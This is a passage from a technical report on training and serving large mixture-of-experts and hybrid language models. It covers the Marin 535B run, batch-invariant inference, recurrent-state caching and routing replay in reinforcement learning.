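Moonshot has since built a much larger model with a related design, Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes it as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a hybrid with 48 billion parameters. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model when it was released in July 2026. It combines Kimi Delta Attention with full attention and a form of MoE that compresses each token's vector before it reaches the experts. It also lets each layer weight the outputs of earlier layers, which adds about 4 per cent to training compute.

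K3 is thus proof that a developer can finish training a very large model with both linear attention and experts. But readers can't tell from a finished model how many loss spikes or restarts happened during training. As with Kimi Linear, K3's success would also be weak evidence about a model with a fixed decay rate.

### A run that anyone could watch

The Marin project's next large model was an MoE, and this time the team tried to find the problems first. Marin 535B-A23B has 535 billion total and 23 billion active parameters. Training began in August 2026 and finished on 5 November after 18 trillion tokens. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, explains that the team spent the month before launch running tests on the new hardware and looking through plots for anything unexpected. They found three problems:

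- In about one test run in ten, an error in a calculation split across processors made the size of the output layer's parameters collapse, roughly once every 10,000 steps.
- With a new optimiser applied to the embedding (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the largest gradient spike was about six times the median. Raising the embedding's learning rate by a fifth made it about 60 times the median, and raising it by two fifths made it about 700 times.
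- Without a z-loss on the output scores, the loss blew up in models trained on unusually large amounts of text for their size.

The team corrected the calculation, took the embedding out of the new optimiser and kept the z-loss. A 1,000-step test would probably not reveal the first problem, even in an affected run. The full run took about 390,000 steps (18 trillion tokens at 46.1 million per step), enough for about 39 such collapses. None of the three problems involved the router or the experts, and all of them could have occurred in a dense model.

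Marin balances the load among its experts with a different method from DeepSeek and Trinity. Each token goes to eight of 384 routed experts and to two shared ones, so a balanced load would give each routed expert about 2.1 per cent of the tokens. A bias rule approaches this share in small steps. Marin instead uses quantile balancing, which in essence calculates directly, from the distribution of an expert's scores over many tokens, how far to shift those scores so that the expert receives about the right share. Marin's version sorts the scores into the bins of a histogram, which takes less computation than ranking them all. Quantile balancing does not force a bias to keep jumping around its best value by a fixed amount, the flaw that Trinity's developers suspected in the standard rule. However, the 535B run did not include a comparison of the two methods.

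The run dropped some tokens, about 3 per cent according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese press report from the run's first weeks. The report also says the team first trained on short sequences of 4,000 tokens to even out the load on the experts, and included shared experts partly to reduce the risk from dropped tokens. A token that loses its place with a routed expert still passes through the shared ones. The figure is second-hand and may not hold for the whole run, because the team later changed the software that sends tokens to experts and lengthened the sequences to 16,000 and then 65,000 tokens.

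About two weeks after the launch, Hall (2026) wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the run was going "almost boringly well", in contrast to the run of the dense 32-billion-parameter model. The difference can't be attributed to the mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, because between the two runs the project also grew from one full-time employee to ten and changed its optimiser, attention layers, data and hardware. The team also had two earlier MoE models to build on, with 129 billion and 67 billion total parameters. Dial reports that both finished with no loss spikes and within 1 per cent of the loss the team had predicted, and says that the team stayed close to their design so that this evidence of stability would still apply.

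The Marin run is unusual evidence because its developers could not have hidden a failure. They streamed the training measurements live, and Dial published the loss at every logged step, marking where the team changed the data, the software or the sequence length. Months before the run ended, Open Athena, which runs the project, also announced a predicted score on Paloma, a standard collection of texts for measuring a model's loss. Most developers announce a model only after it has succeeded, so the published runs are a favourable sample. Runs announced in advance would include failures, but there are still too few of them to estimate how often large MoE models fail.

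A prediction can also partly make up for the lack of a matching dense model. From the losses of its dense models, Marin calculated how much compute a dense model would have needed to match its 129-billion-parameter MoE. According to Hall, it would have needed 6.7 times as much in theory, although the actual saving on the processors used was 3.6 times. This compares efficiency but not stability, because a fitted curve has no spikes. Predicted loss is also only a coarse test of whether a run is going well. If the predicted loss were 2.0, a result within 1 per cent could be off by 0.02, or about 2 per cent in perplexity. A stalled run like Trinity Large's first attempts would clearly miss such a target, but a run with a poor balancing method might not, because the choice of method changed perplexity by only 2.5 per cent in Omi and colleagues' larger model.

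## Measurements of running models

On most servers, a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. This is unexpected, because the model's parameters no longer change once it is in service, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token instead of choosing one at random.

### Sums that depend on other users

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of an addition can depend on its order:

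(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is so small compared with 10²⁰ that it is lost in rounding. A language model adds thousands of numbers at every step, and adding them in a different order can change the last digits of the result. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the software picks. Every later token is then based on a different text.

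Experiments in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) point to batch size as the reason the order of addition changes, a batch being the requests that a server processes together. In a large batch, each GPU core can add up whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the parts. It might add 100 numbers straight through in one case and as five groups of 20 in the other. A common alternative explanation is that a GPU's cores finish their work at unpredictable times, but repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gave identical bits every time.

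The server would produce identical outputs if it received the same requests in the same batches. But the batches depend on how many other people are sending requests, which users can't see or control, so their answers vary. Preventing this requires batch invariance, meaning that a request gets bit-identical output whatever other requests the server processes with it.

Thinking Machines measured the effect on Qwen3-235B-A22B, an MoE model. It asked the model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer, and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When Thinking Machines replaced the kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU) with batch-invariant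 ones, all 1,000 answers were identical.

They measured the slowdown on a dense model, Qwen3-8B, by generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens. This took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with a better attention kernel. The last time is 62 per cent longer than normal, but they had put little effort into optimisation, so the slowdown could probably be reduced. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar results for SGLang, another serving program. In 50 trials of one test, in which prompts of different lengths shared a batch, normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs and deterministic mode always produced one.

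Dense models are affected too. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) tested three dense models on school mathematics problems at temperature zero. Switching between two implementations of attention changed the text of 39 to 55 per cent of the answers. Rerunning Qwen3-8B with the same implementation changed less than 1 per cent of its answers. The switch had little effect on accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored 90.2 per cent with one implementation and 92.6 per cent with the other, a difference of six problems out of 256.

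Higher precision makes such changes rarer. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), two implementations of attention agreed almost perfectly in 32-bit arithmetic, but in bfloat16 they gave different most probable tokens on 8 per cent of prompts.

A retention layer would have the same problem, because it computes its queries, keys and values with the same kind of matrix multiplication. Its chunkwise form also adds numbers in an order that depends on where the software splits the prompt.

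### What experts add

An MoE model makes the same rounding errors as a dense one, but in an MoE model these errors can also change which expert the router picks when two nearly tie. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, point out that this can substantially change the probabilities of the next token. An expert's batch consists of the tokens that the router sends to it, so its size depends on what other users write as well as on how many of them there are.

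Verma tested whether MoE models vary more by running one prompt alone and in several kinds of batch, and repeating the whole procedure five times:

| Model | Type | Different answers per round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Dense | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MoE | 3.8 on average |

The MoE models varied at least as much as the dense ones, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single prompt and four models that differ in many other ways. An earlier single round gave two answers for Qwen3-8B and four for Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the counts are unstable. Verma did not record which experts the routers chose, so the extra variation in gpt-oss-20b could have another cause.

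If an expert has limited capacity, it may drop a token in one batch but have room for it in a batch that sends it fewer tokens. The answer could then change even if all the arithmetic were exact, so batch-invariant kernels would not prevent it. The only remedies are to leave enough capacity for every token or to use software without a capacity limit. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical answers from an MoE model by changing only the kernels, so its server was probably not dropping tokens.

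### The claim about GPT-4

Many people have blamed MoE routing for the inconsistency of commercial models. The developer Sherman Chann, named by the Chinese outlet 机器之心 in *你有没深入想过,什么造成了GPT-4的输出很随机?*, argued this in a blog post on 4 August 2023. Best of AI's summary of the post, *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE* (2023), gives as its main evidence that GPT-4's answers varied substantially more at temperature zero than those of other OpenAI models. A user on OpenAI's forum repeated the idea in the thread *Why the API output is inconsistent*, describing tokens from different requests as competing with one another, and listed floating-point addition as a second possible cause.

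The argument depends on GPT-4 being an MoE model, which OpenAI had not confirmed. The belief that it was one owed much to *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), a report published the month before Chann's post. The report itself says that OpenAI was keeping the architecture closed. Chann's explanation also requires OpenAI's servers to have limited each expert's capacity, and outsiders don't know whether they did.

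The work on batch invariance weakens the claim considerably. Dense models also give varying answers, so inconsistency alone doesn't indicate that a model uses experts. Thinking Machines also made an MoE model completely repeatable without changing its routing rule, so MoE models don't have to be inconsistent. Chann could still be right that GPT-4 varied more than its predecessors, and near-ties at the router are a plausible reason. But GPT-4 may also have run in different batches, on different software or with more processors per request. Only OpenAI could separate these causes, by recording which experts the router chose for repeated requests.

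### DeepSeek-V4's kernels

DeepSeek built batch invariance into the software for V4 from the start so that pretraining, post-training and generation would agree bit for bit. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this meant giving up several standard ways of keeping a GPU busy.

For attention, DeepSeek gave up split-KV, which divides the work for one text among several cores. Without it, cores can sit idle. If a GPU has 100 cores and must process 110 texts with one core each, it needs two rounds, and 90 cores are idle in the second. DeepSeek therefore uses two kernels. One handles the full rounds with a single core per text. The other spreads each remaining text over several cores, but adds the numbers in exactly the order that a single core would.

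DeepSeek replaced Nvidia's cuBLAS library with its own for matrix multiplication, and in most cases it stopped splitting long sums among cores. It calls the overhead for attention "negligible" and says its matrix multiplication is at least as fast as the standard split version in most major scenarios, but it gives no figures for either. Thinking Machines lost about 20 per cent on matrix multiplication with an unoptimised kernel, so careful engineering may account for the difference, but outside measurements would make DeepSeek's claim more convincing.

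Determinism is a separate goal, important mainly in training, and means that running the same batch twice gives the same bits. When several cores add gradients to the same place in memory, the order depends on which finishes first. DeepSeek gives each core its own space and then adds the results in a fixed order. Experts create another source of randomness, because results sent from different processors to the same destination can arrive in a different order each time. DeepSeek fixes the order of the tokens in advance and keeps the data from different processors apart. Engineers can then replay the same steps to look for the cause of a loss spike.

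These properties depend on the software, so they may not carry over to other hardware. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (Huang, 2026) describes a version of V4-Flash for AMD processors that adds the experts' outputs in a fixed order when it reads long prompts. The first output token still differed between rounds for two of 16 requests of about 16,000 tokens each, though not for requests of 8,000 or 32,000 tokens. Fixing the order in one part of the model was evidently not enough to make the output reproducible.

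### Memory and waiting in an MoE server

At four bits each, V4-Flash's 13 billion active parameters would take up 6.5 gigabytes of memory, but the server needs at least 142 gigabytes to hold all 284 billion. Huang used eight processors with 64 gigabytes each.

Sharing the server among many users spreads this cost. Huang measured 89 output tokens a second for one request and 1,327 for 64 simultaneous requests. The total rose 15-fold, but the speed for each user fell to less than a quarter of the single-request speed. One reason is probably that larger batches use more experts. Each token is routed to six of 256 experts in each layer. If routing were even and independent, 64 tokens would need about 200 different experts, and the processors would have to read the weights of all 200. A dense model reads the same weights for one token as for 64, so batching saves it more reading. Huang's figures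 don't separate this effect from the time spent on attention and communication.

Uneven load causes further delay. In the earlier example, four experts received 30, 16, 10 and 8 tokens. If each expert has its own processor, every request in the batch has to wait for the processor with 30 tokens, almost twice the average of 16. Balancing during training evens out the load only on average. If most users ask for code at the same moment, the experts that handle code will be overloaded.

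A server can avoid this by dividing every expert equally among all the processors. In an earlier set-up with four processors, Huang got 14 to 15 tokens a second for a single request with whole experts on separate processors, and about 20 with divided experts. Some imbalance was unavoidable with whole experts, because six were active and at least one processor had to run two or more. But dividing the experts also removed an exchange of data between processors and changed the size of the matrices, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of imbalance. Huang says that it does not isolate the effect of communication either. With hundreds of small experts and many processors, the divided pieces become too small to use a GPU well.

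### Reusing a prefix when the state can't go back

Hybrids keep memory and time per token constant only in their recurrent layers, because the cache in their attention layers still grows. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (Scholak, 2025) quotes developers' figures for two hybrids. Kimi Linear, with full attention in a quarter of its layers, cuts the cache by 75 per cent and generates text six times as fast at a million tokens. Nvidia's Jet-Nemotron-2B has 23 times the throughput of Qwen3-1.7B at 8,000 tokens and 47 times at 64,000. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an attention model without a recurrent state for the whole text, also compresses its cache, to a tenth of the size of its predecessor's at a million tokens.

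The fixed-size state causes difficulties when requests share a beginning, such as the same instructions, document or earlier conversation. Servers save the cache for this shared prefix so that they don't have to process it again, and the gain can be large. With a prefix of about 3,000 tokens and 40 questions, Verma found that prefix caching made the dense Qwen3-8B five to eight times as fast per question. (It also changed the text of 30 to 52 per cent of answers in a separate test of three dense models, since it changes the order of additions.)

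A server can keep the first 5,000 entries of a key-value cache and discard the rest, but it can't roll a recurrent state back to an earlier token. In a small example from *HiState* (2026), the saved state covers two more tokens than the new request shares. The server can still use the cached keys and values, but it can't recover the earlier state from the later one, so it has to process the whole prefix again. *Marconi* (2024) calls this "all or nothing" reuse and says that no system at the time supported prefix caching for hybrid models.

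In late 2025, Scholak complained that serving software for efficient attention could still lack prefix caching, and argued that a transformer with a cached prefix loses its disadvantage in memory and computation. This is overstated for long answers, because attention rereads the cached prefix for every new token. But it explains why a hybrid that is faster in a test with fresh prompts may not be faster in a chat service.

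By 2026, serving software had partly solved the problem by saving copies of the state. Wang and Wang (2026) report in *FrontierReplay* that vLLM, a widely used serving program, saves a copy every 528 tokens for Qwen3.5-9B and every 1,568 for Falcon-H1-7B. If a shared prefix ends at token 1,500, vLLM can restore the Qwen state from token 1,056 but has no earlier Falcon state to restore. Across four kinds of workload, the gaps between copies wasted 2 to 8 per cent of the reusable tokens for Qwen and 6 to 20 per cent for Falcon. More frequent copies would waste fewer tokens but use a lot of memory, since each copy is 49 megabytes for Qwen and 67 for Falcon.

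Wang and Wang save copies of the recurrent state only where they expect another request to branch off, such as the end of a turn in a conversation. They found that 79 to 100 per cent of reusable tokens belonged to prefixes that ended at such a boundary. Stopping the model at each boundary to save a state would slow the server down, so they let the model process the prompt without interruption and log the inputs to the recurrent layers. They then recompute only the state updates up to the boundary. This takes between a sixth and a thirty-seventh as much computation per token as running the whole model, and gives exactly the same state. The median wait for the first token fell by 16 to 89 per cent.

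*Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026) describes a less compute-intensive approach, which rebuilds an approximate state from only the last part of the prefix. This assumes that the state retains little of the earlier text. Wang and Wang found that the approach lowered accuracy by 13 to 17 per cent on texts of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, so the earlier text evidently still mattered. They were testing a competitor to their own system, but one would expect such a drop when a model uses slow decay to retain distant text.

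Speculative decoding has the same problem. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first mistake. A server using a cache can delete the entries for the rejected tokens, but one using a state needs a copy of the state from before the mistake. For the 6.7-billion-parameter RetNet, saving a copy after each of five drafted tokens would take up 670 megabytes per text.

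Retention could in principle run its update backwards, if the server has kept the rejected tokens' keys and values:

Sₙ₋₁ = (Sₙ − KₙᵀVₙ) / γ

Each division by γ also enlarges earlier rounding errors. Going back five tokens in RetNet's fastest-decaying head would enlarge them by 17 per cent, but going back 1,000 would multiply them by about 6 × 10¹³. The method might therefore suit speculative decoding, but not long prefixes.

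### How precisely to store a state

Rounding matters more for a recurrent state than for a key-value cache. *Low-Discrepancy Dither for Quantized Recurrent State Caches* (2026) points out that a cached key doesn't change after it is rounded, whereas a rounded state is used to compute the next one. Errors in the state can therefore build up over thousands of tokens.

In an extreme case, RetNet's slowest-decaying head multiplies its state by 1 − 1/512 at each token, so an entry of 1 should become about 0.998. The exact result lies halfway between 1 and about 0.996, the nearest numbers bfloat16 can store, and the standard rule for ties rounds it back to 1. Other values also round back to themselves, so a state stored in bfloat16 would never fade if new tokens added nothing.

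Stochastic rounding avoids this drift by choosing between the two neighbouring numbers at random, with the nearer one more likely. In this example it would pick 1 and 0.996 equally often, so the state would fade at the right average rate. The report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes such a problem in Nvidia's hybrid MoE model. Storing the states of the model's Mamba layers in FP16, a 16-bit format, made its answers up to 37 per cent longer. Stochastic rounding restored the normal length, and Nvidia adopted it.

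Bfloat16 is riskier than FP16 because its rounding errors are about eight times as large. *Lost in Rounding* (2026) reports that storing states in bfloat16 instead of 32 bits let a server handle twice as many requests per GPU, but hybrid reasoning models then reasoned at greater length, which offset part of the gain. It also cites a test in which bfloat16 states lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score on a mathematics competition from 87.9 to 72.1 per cent. That test found little benefit from stochastic rounding, contrary to Nvidia's experience. The two results involve different formats and different layers (Mamba-2 in Nemotron, Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3.5), so neither settles what retention would need.

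vLLM's developers made 32-bit states the default after bfloat16 states caused one Nemotron model to generate text without stopping. Using 32 bits for the 6.7-billion-parameter RetNet would double its state to 268 megabytes, so the text would have to be twice as long before the state used less memory than a 16-bit cache.

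## Experiments on reinforcement learning after pretraining

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics, programming and reasoning. The model generates several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the tokens of correct answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely. Because the model learns from its own outputs, numerical differences that would only make a finished model's outputs less repeatable can disrupt training.

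### Two programs and one ratio

One program, such as SGLang or vLLM, usually generates the answers, and another, such as Megatron, computes the updates. Both use the same weights, and the method assumes that both give each token the same probability.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method, compares answers to the same problem. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two of four answers are correct, the correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones have −1.

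Generating answers is slow, so developers often update the model several times on one batch. After the first update, the model differs from the one that wrote the answers. GRPO corrects for this by giving each token an importance ratio:

wₜ = π_new(yₜ) / π_old(yₜ)

Here π_old and π_new are the training program's probabilities for token yₜ, given the text before it, under the old and the current weights. GRPO stops raising a token's probability once the ratio passes an upper limit, and stops lowering it once the ratio falls below a lower limit. The upper limit is 1.27 and the lower limit is 0.8 in most of the experiments below.

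But the generating program chose the token, with its own probability μ_old. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split the full ratio into two factors:

π_new / μ_old = (π_old / μ_old) × (π_new / π_old)

The first factor is the training-inference mismatch, and the second is staleness, the effect of updates since the model generated the answer. Suppose the generating program gave a token a probability of 0.20, the training program gives it 0.16 with the same weights, and a later update raises it to 0.24. The full ratio is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, which is within the limits. GRPO uses only the second factor, 1.5, which is outside them, so it stops learning from the token.

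Dense models have this mismatch too. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) attributes the mismatch to differences in number formats, kernels and the order of additions, and notes that it exists before the first update. For example, one program may round an intermediate result to bfloat16 while the other keeps it in 32 bits.

### Different experts for the same token

Ma and colleagues measured how much routing adds to the mismatch. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model with 48 layers and 128 experts per layer, answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang. They then ran the answers, about 20 million tokens, through Megatron with the same weights. About 10 per cent of router decisions differed between the two programs, and 94 per cent of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.

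The second figure largely follows from the first, although it sounds more alarming. If each of the 48 routers independently differed 10 per cent of the time, more than 99 per cent of tokens would have at least one difference. The real differences must be somewhat concentrated in particular tokens.

To compare the resulting probabilities, they estimated the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

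divergence ≈ average over tokens of (r − 1 − ln r), where r = π / μ

A token adds nothing to the divergence if the two programs give it the same probability, and 0.31 if the training program gives it twice the probability that the other does. The divergence was 1.5 × 10⁻³ for the MoE model and 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ for the dense Qwen3-8B. The errors were uneven across tokens, but if every token were off by the same proportion, these figures would correspond to errors of about 5.5 and 3.6 per cent. Differences of more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the MoE model as in the dense one.

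This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts. The dense model uses all eight billion of its parameters for each token, while the MoE model uses about three billion of its 30 billion, and the two also differ in depth and width. Changing only the routing within one model gives better evidence.

### Replaying the recorded choice

Ma and colleagues did this with a method called Rollout Routing Replay (a rollout is an answer that the model generates for training). For each token and MoE layer:

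1. The generating program records which experts the router picked.
2. The training program computes the router's scores from its own version of the token's vector.
3. It skips the top-k choice and uses the recorded experts.
4. It applies softmax to its own scores for those experts and weights their outputs accordingly.

In the earlier near-tie example, the output drops from 8.39 to 5.70 if rounding makes the training program pick experts 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 2. Replay restores the original pair and the output of 8.39. Recomputing the weights in step 4 lets the router keep learning, because a recorded weight would have no gradient.

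Replay cut the divergence from 1.5 × 10⁻³ to 7.5 × 10⁻⁴. About half of this model's mismatch therefore came from the choice of experts. A further test covered four models:

| Model | Experts per layer | Divergence without replay (× 10⁻³) | With replay (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 1.37 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 4.06 | 1.17 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 64 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

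Replay helped in every case. Even without replay, Moonlight had less mismatch than the dense Qwen3-8B (0.64 × 10⁻³), so MoE models don't always have more mismatch than dense ones.

### Training with and without replay

Ma and colleagues then trained models with GRPO, usually for up to 180 steps. The scores are the best that each run reached, in per cent:

| Model and task | Updates per batch | GRPO alone | Collapsed at step | GRPO with replay |
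|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned on instructions, maths | 8 | 48.8 | 120 | 68.1 |
| The same model, maths | 1 | 62.2 | 60 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, base model, maths | 1 | 61.7 | 105 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned on long reasoning, maths | 1 | 75.3 | 40 | 76.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, maths | 1 | 23.6 | 100 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, software engineering | 1 | 31.8 | 90 | 38.6 |

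All six runs without replay collapsed, and none of the runs with replay did. Each setting had only one run with replay and one without, but a difference this consistent is unlikely to be chance. The five settings with one update per batch are the most informative. They have no staleness for replay to reduce, so its benefit there must come from reducing the mismatch.

The mismatch also grew as runs approached collapse. In one run, the two programs' probabilities eventually differed by more than a factor of two on over 10 per cent of tokens, while with replay the share stayed below 0.01 per cent. Replay acts directly on the mismatch and prevented the collapse, which suggests that the mismatch was a contributing cause and not just a symptom.

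Freezing the router's parameters did not help, and the run still collapsed at about step 120. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the whole model degrades, not just the router. Freezing also leaves much of the mismatch in place, because the router still receives slightly different vectors in the two programs and can pick different experts.

An alternative is to leave the routing unchanged and multiply each token's update by the mismatch factor, π_old/μ_old, capped at 2. With one update per batch, this raised the instruction-tuned model's best score to 66.2, but the run still collapsed at step 105. With the base model, the correction prevented collapse and the score reached 69.2, close to the 70.7 reached with replay. Combining the correction with replay gave no clear gain over replay alone.

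Replay made training 3.45 per cent slower per token in a ten-step test. The overhead evidently depends on the implementation. In *Relax*, Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2026) report an overhead of 1.9 per cent in their own training software but 32 per cent in veRL, which Ma and colleagues used. The records also take up about 60 megabytes for an answer of 32,000 tokens in a model with 60 layers and eight active experts, according to RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on another training system. A batch of 2,048 such answers would need over 120 gigabytes.

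### One ratio for the whole answer

Alibaba's Qwen team had already met a related problem. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that each update changed about 10 per cent of the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base used for the same answer. This is staleness, though it happens to be about as large as the difference Ma and colleagues found between the two programs. The importance ratios fluctuated so much that GRPO did not converge properly.

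The team's first remedy was an older form of replay, in which the training program records its own choice of experts before the updates and reuses it during them. This needs extra memory and communication, and it does nothing about differences between the two programs. Their second remedy, GSPO, replaces the token ratios with a single ratio for an answer y of n tokens:

s = (π_new(y) / π_old(y))^(1/n)

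Here s is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in an answer of 10,000 becomes five times as likely, its ratio of 5 is far outside GRPO's limits, but s is only 1.00016. GSPO's limits are much tighter (0.9997 and 1.0004), and it excludes whole answers instead of single tokens. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, the same change would raise s to about 1.0016, and GSPO could exclude the whole answer. In the team's experiments, GSPO excluded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet it learned faster and did not need replay.

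Why GSPO works is less clear. *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) argues that averaging keeps the ratio stable even if 10 per cent of tokens switch experts. That is true if the switches raise some probabilities and lower others. If they raised all of those tokens' probabilities by 1 per cent, s would be 1.001, above the limit. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B that kept GSPO's limits but did not weight the updates by the ratio. The learning curves with and without the weighting mostly overlapped, so excluding unusual answers may matter more than the weighting.

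Ma and colleagues' tests don't fully support Zheng and colleagues' claim that GSPO "fundamentally resolves" the problem of changing experts. With eight updates per batch, GSPO completed all 180 steps and reached 66.8, whereas GRPO alone had collapsed. GRPO with replay reached 68.1 and GSPO with replay reached 69.0, but such small differences between single runs can't establish a ranking. On the model fine-tuned for long reasoning, with four updates per batch, GSPO collapsed at step 90, while GRPO with replay remained stable.

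### Bias and outdated routes

Replay trains the model with recorded experts, but in the finished model its router will select experts. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng and colleagues argue that this biases training, because the update improves a model with fixed routes instead of the one developers will use. Only experiments can show whether the bias outweighs the gain in stability.

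Theirs used a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. To make the mismatch larger, they generated answers in an 8-bit format and trained in bfloat16. The best method depended on how often they reused each batch:

| Updates per batch | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | The mismatch correction alone worked best, and Rollout Routing Replay brought no gain |
| 2 | The older replay did better than Rollout Routing Replay |
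| 4 or 8 | Rollout Routing Replay did better, and the older replay could not keep training stable |

With one update per batch, training collapsed quickly without the mismatch correction, even with Rollout Routing Replay. This contradicts Ma and colleagues, whose runs were stable with replay and no correction. Zheng and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The earlier runs lasted at most 180 steps, and they generated answers in bfloat16. The second reason is plausible because replay aligns the choice of experts but leaves the other rounding differences, which are much larger with 8-bit numbers. Longer runs with bfloat16 generation would help separate the two explanations.

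A recorded route can also become outdated. Updates may lead the router to give a higher score to an expert that replay prevents it from using, so that expert learns nothing from the token. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PR²*, try to anticipate these changes by adding a small predictor to each router. The predictor initially has no effect. While the software records routes, the predictor adds a correction to the router's scores. The software uses the corrected scores to pick experts, then replays that choice during training. After the first update on a batch, the predictor learns to match the updated router's scoring, and it is then used on the next batch.

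On four sets of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base reached these average scores:

| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | GRPO with older replay | GRPO with predicted routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 46.8 |
| 4 | 30.6 | 36.5 | 33.2 | 46.2 |
| 8 | 30.3 | 33.2 | 33.7 | 41.9 |

The gains are surprisingly large given how little the routing changed. At the end of training, the recorded experts exactly matched the current router's choice in 88.8 per cent of cases with the older replay and in 91 to 92 per cent with prediction. The predictor also changes which experts the model uses while recording, so some of the benefit may come from that instead of the closer match.

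The baselines were also weak. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, GRPO reached 31.0 per cent with two updates per batch, and predicted routes raised this to 47.7. Ma and colleagues had trained the same base model with GRPO on different problems, using one update per batch, and reached 50.6 before the run collapsed. The gains were smaller on two other models. Compared with the older replay, predicted routes raised Moonlight's average by 1.2 to 3.4 points and a small OLMoE model's by less than one point.

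### When generation and training overlap

In asynchronous training, the model keeps generating answers while the training program updates it, so no processor has to wait for the longest answer. A single answer can then contain tokens from several versions of the model.

Replay is harder when a weight update arrives halfway through an answer. The generating program usually processes the first half again with the new weights, which may select different experts, and then continues. The first half's tokens were generated using the old routes, but the second half's tokens depend, through the cache, on the new routes for the first half. Ma and colleagues show that no single set of recorded routes is right for both halves. Training on the halves separately solves this but repeats some of the computation. The program could instead keep the old cache, but the second half would then rely on keys and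 values from outdated weights.

RadixArk says that replay might have "only limited effects" in asynchronous training because many other factors contribute to the mismatch. For example, when a model uses tools over several turns, the software may turn the conversation into text and back into tokens. The training program may then receive different tokens from those the model wrote, which can happen with a dense model too. RadixArk left replay off when it trained GLM-5.2, an MoE model with 744 billion total and 40 billion active parameters. But it did not compare training with and without replay, and the speed it reports covers only 30 steps, far too few to show whether training stays stable.

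### A precision fault in a hybrid model

Greater precision can reduce the mismatch without changing the routing. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports that the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in bfloat16, which rounds more coarsely. This is compatible with Ma and colleagues' account, since rounding causes the initial difference between the programs and routing enlarges it. Smaller rounding errors should also cause fewer routers to switch experts.

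The main evidence on linear attention comes from MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model that MiniMax (2025) developed from its 456-billion-parameter hybrid. During reinforcement learning, the rewards stopped growing because the generating and training code gave different probabilities for the same tokens. MiniMax's engineers traced the error to the output layer, which turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and fixed it by computing that layer in 32-bit precision. MiniMax nevertheless presents thepro​blem as a challenge of the hybrid architecture.

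The fault was therefore in a layer that dense transformers also have, not in lightning attention or the experts. Errors in that layer affect token probabilities directly. Bfloat16 represents scores between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so if two programs round a token's score to neighbouring values, its odds against any other token differ by 13 per cent. After the fix, MiniMax completed the reinforcement learning in three weeks on 512 GPUs.

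Before reinforcement learning, MiniMax trained the model on longer texts, and when it increased the length too quickly, the gradients could suddenly explode. MiniMax attributes this to lightning attention, whose decay rates differ between layers, so that earlier layers attend mainly to nearby text and adapt more slowly than later ones. Lengthening the texts in four stages, from 32,000 tokens to a million, eased the problem. MiniMax reports no test of this explanation, which would not apply directly to RetNet because its decay rates are the same in every layer.

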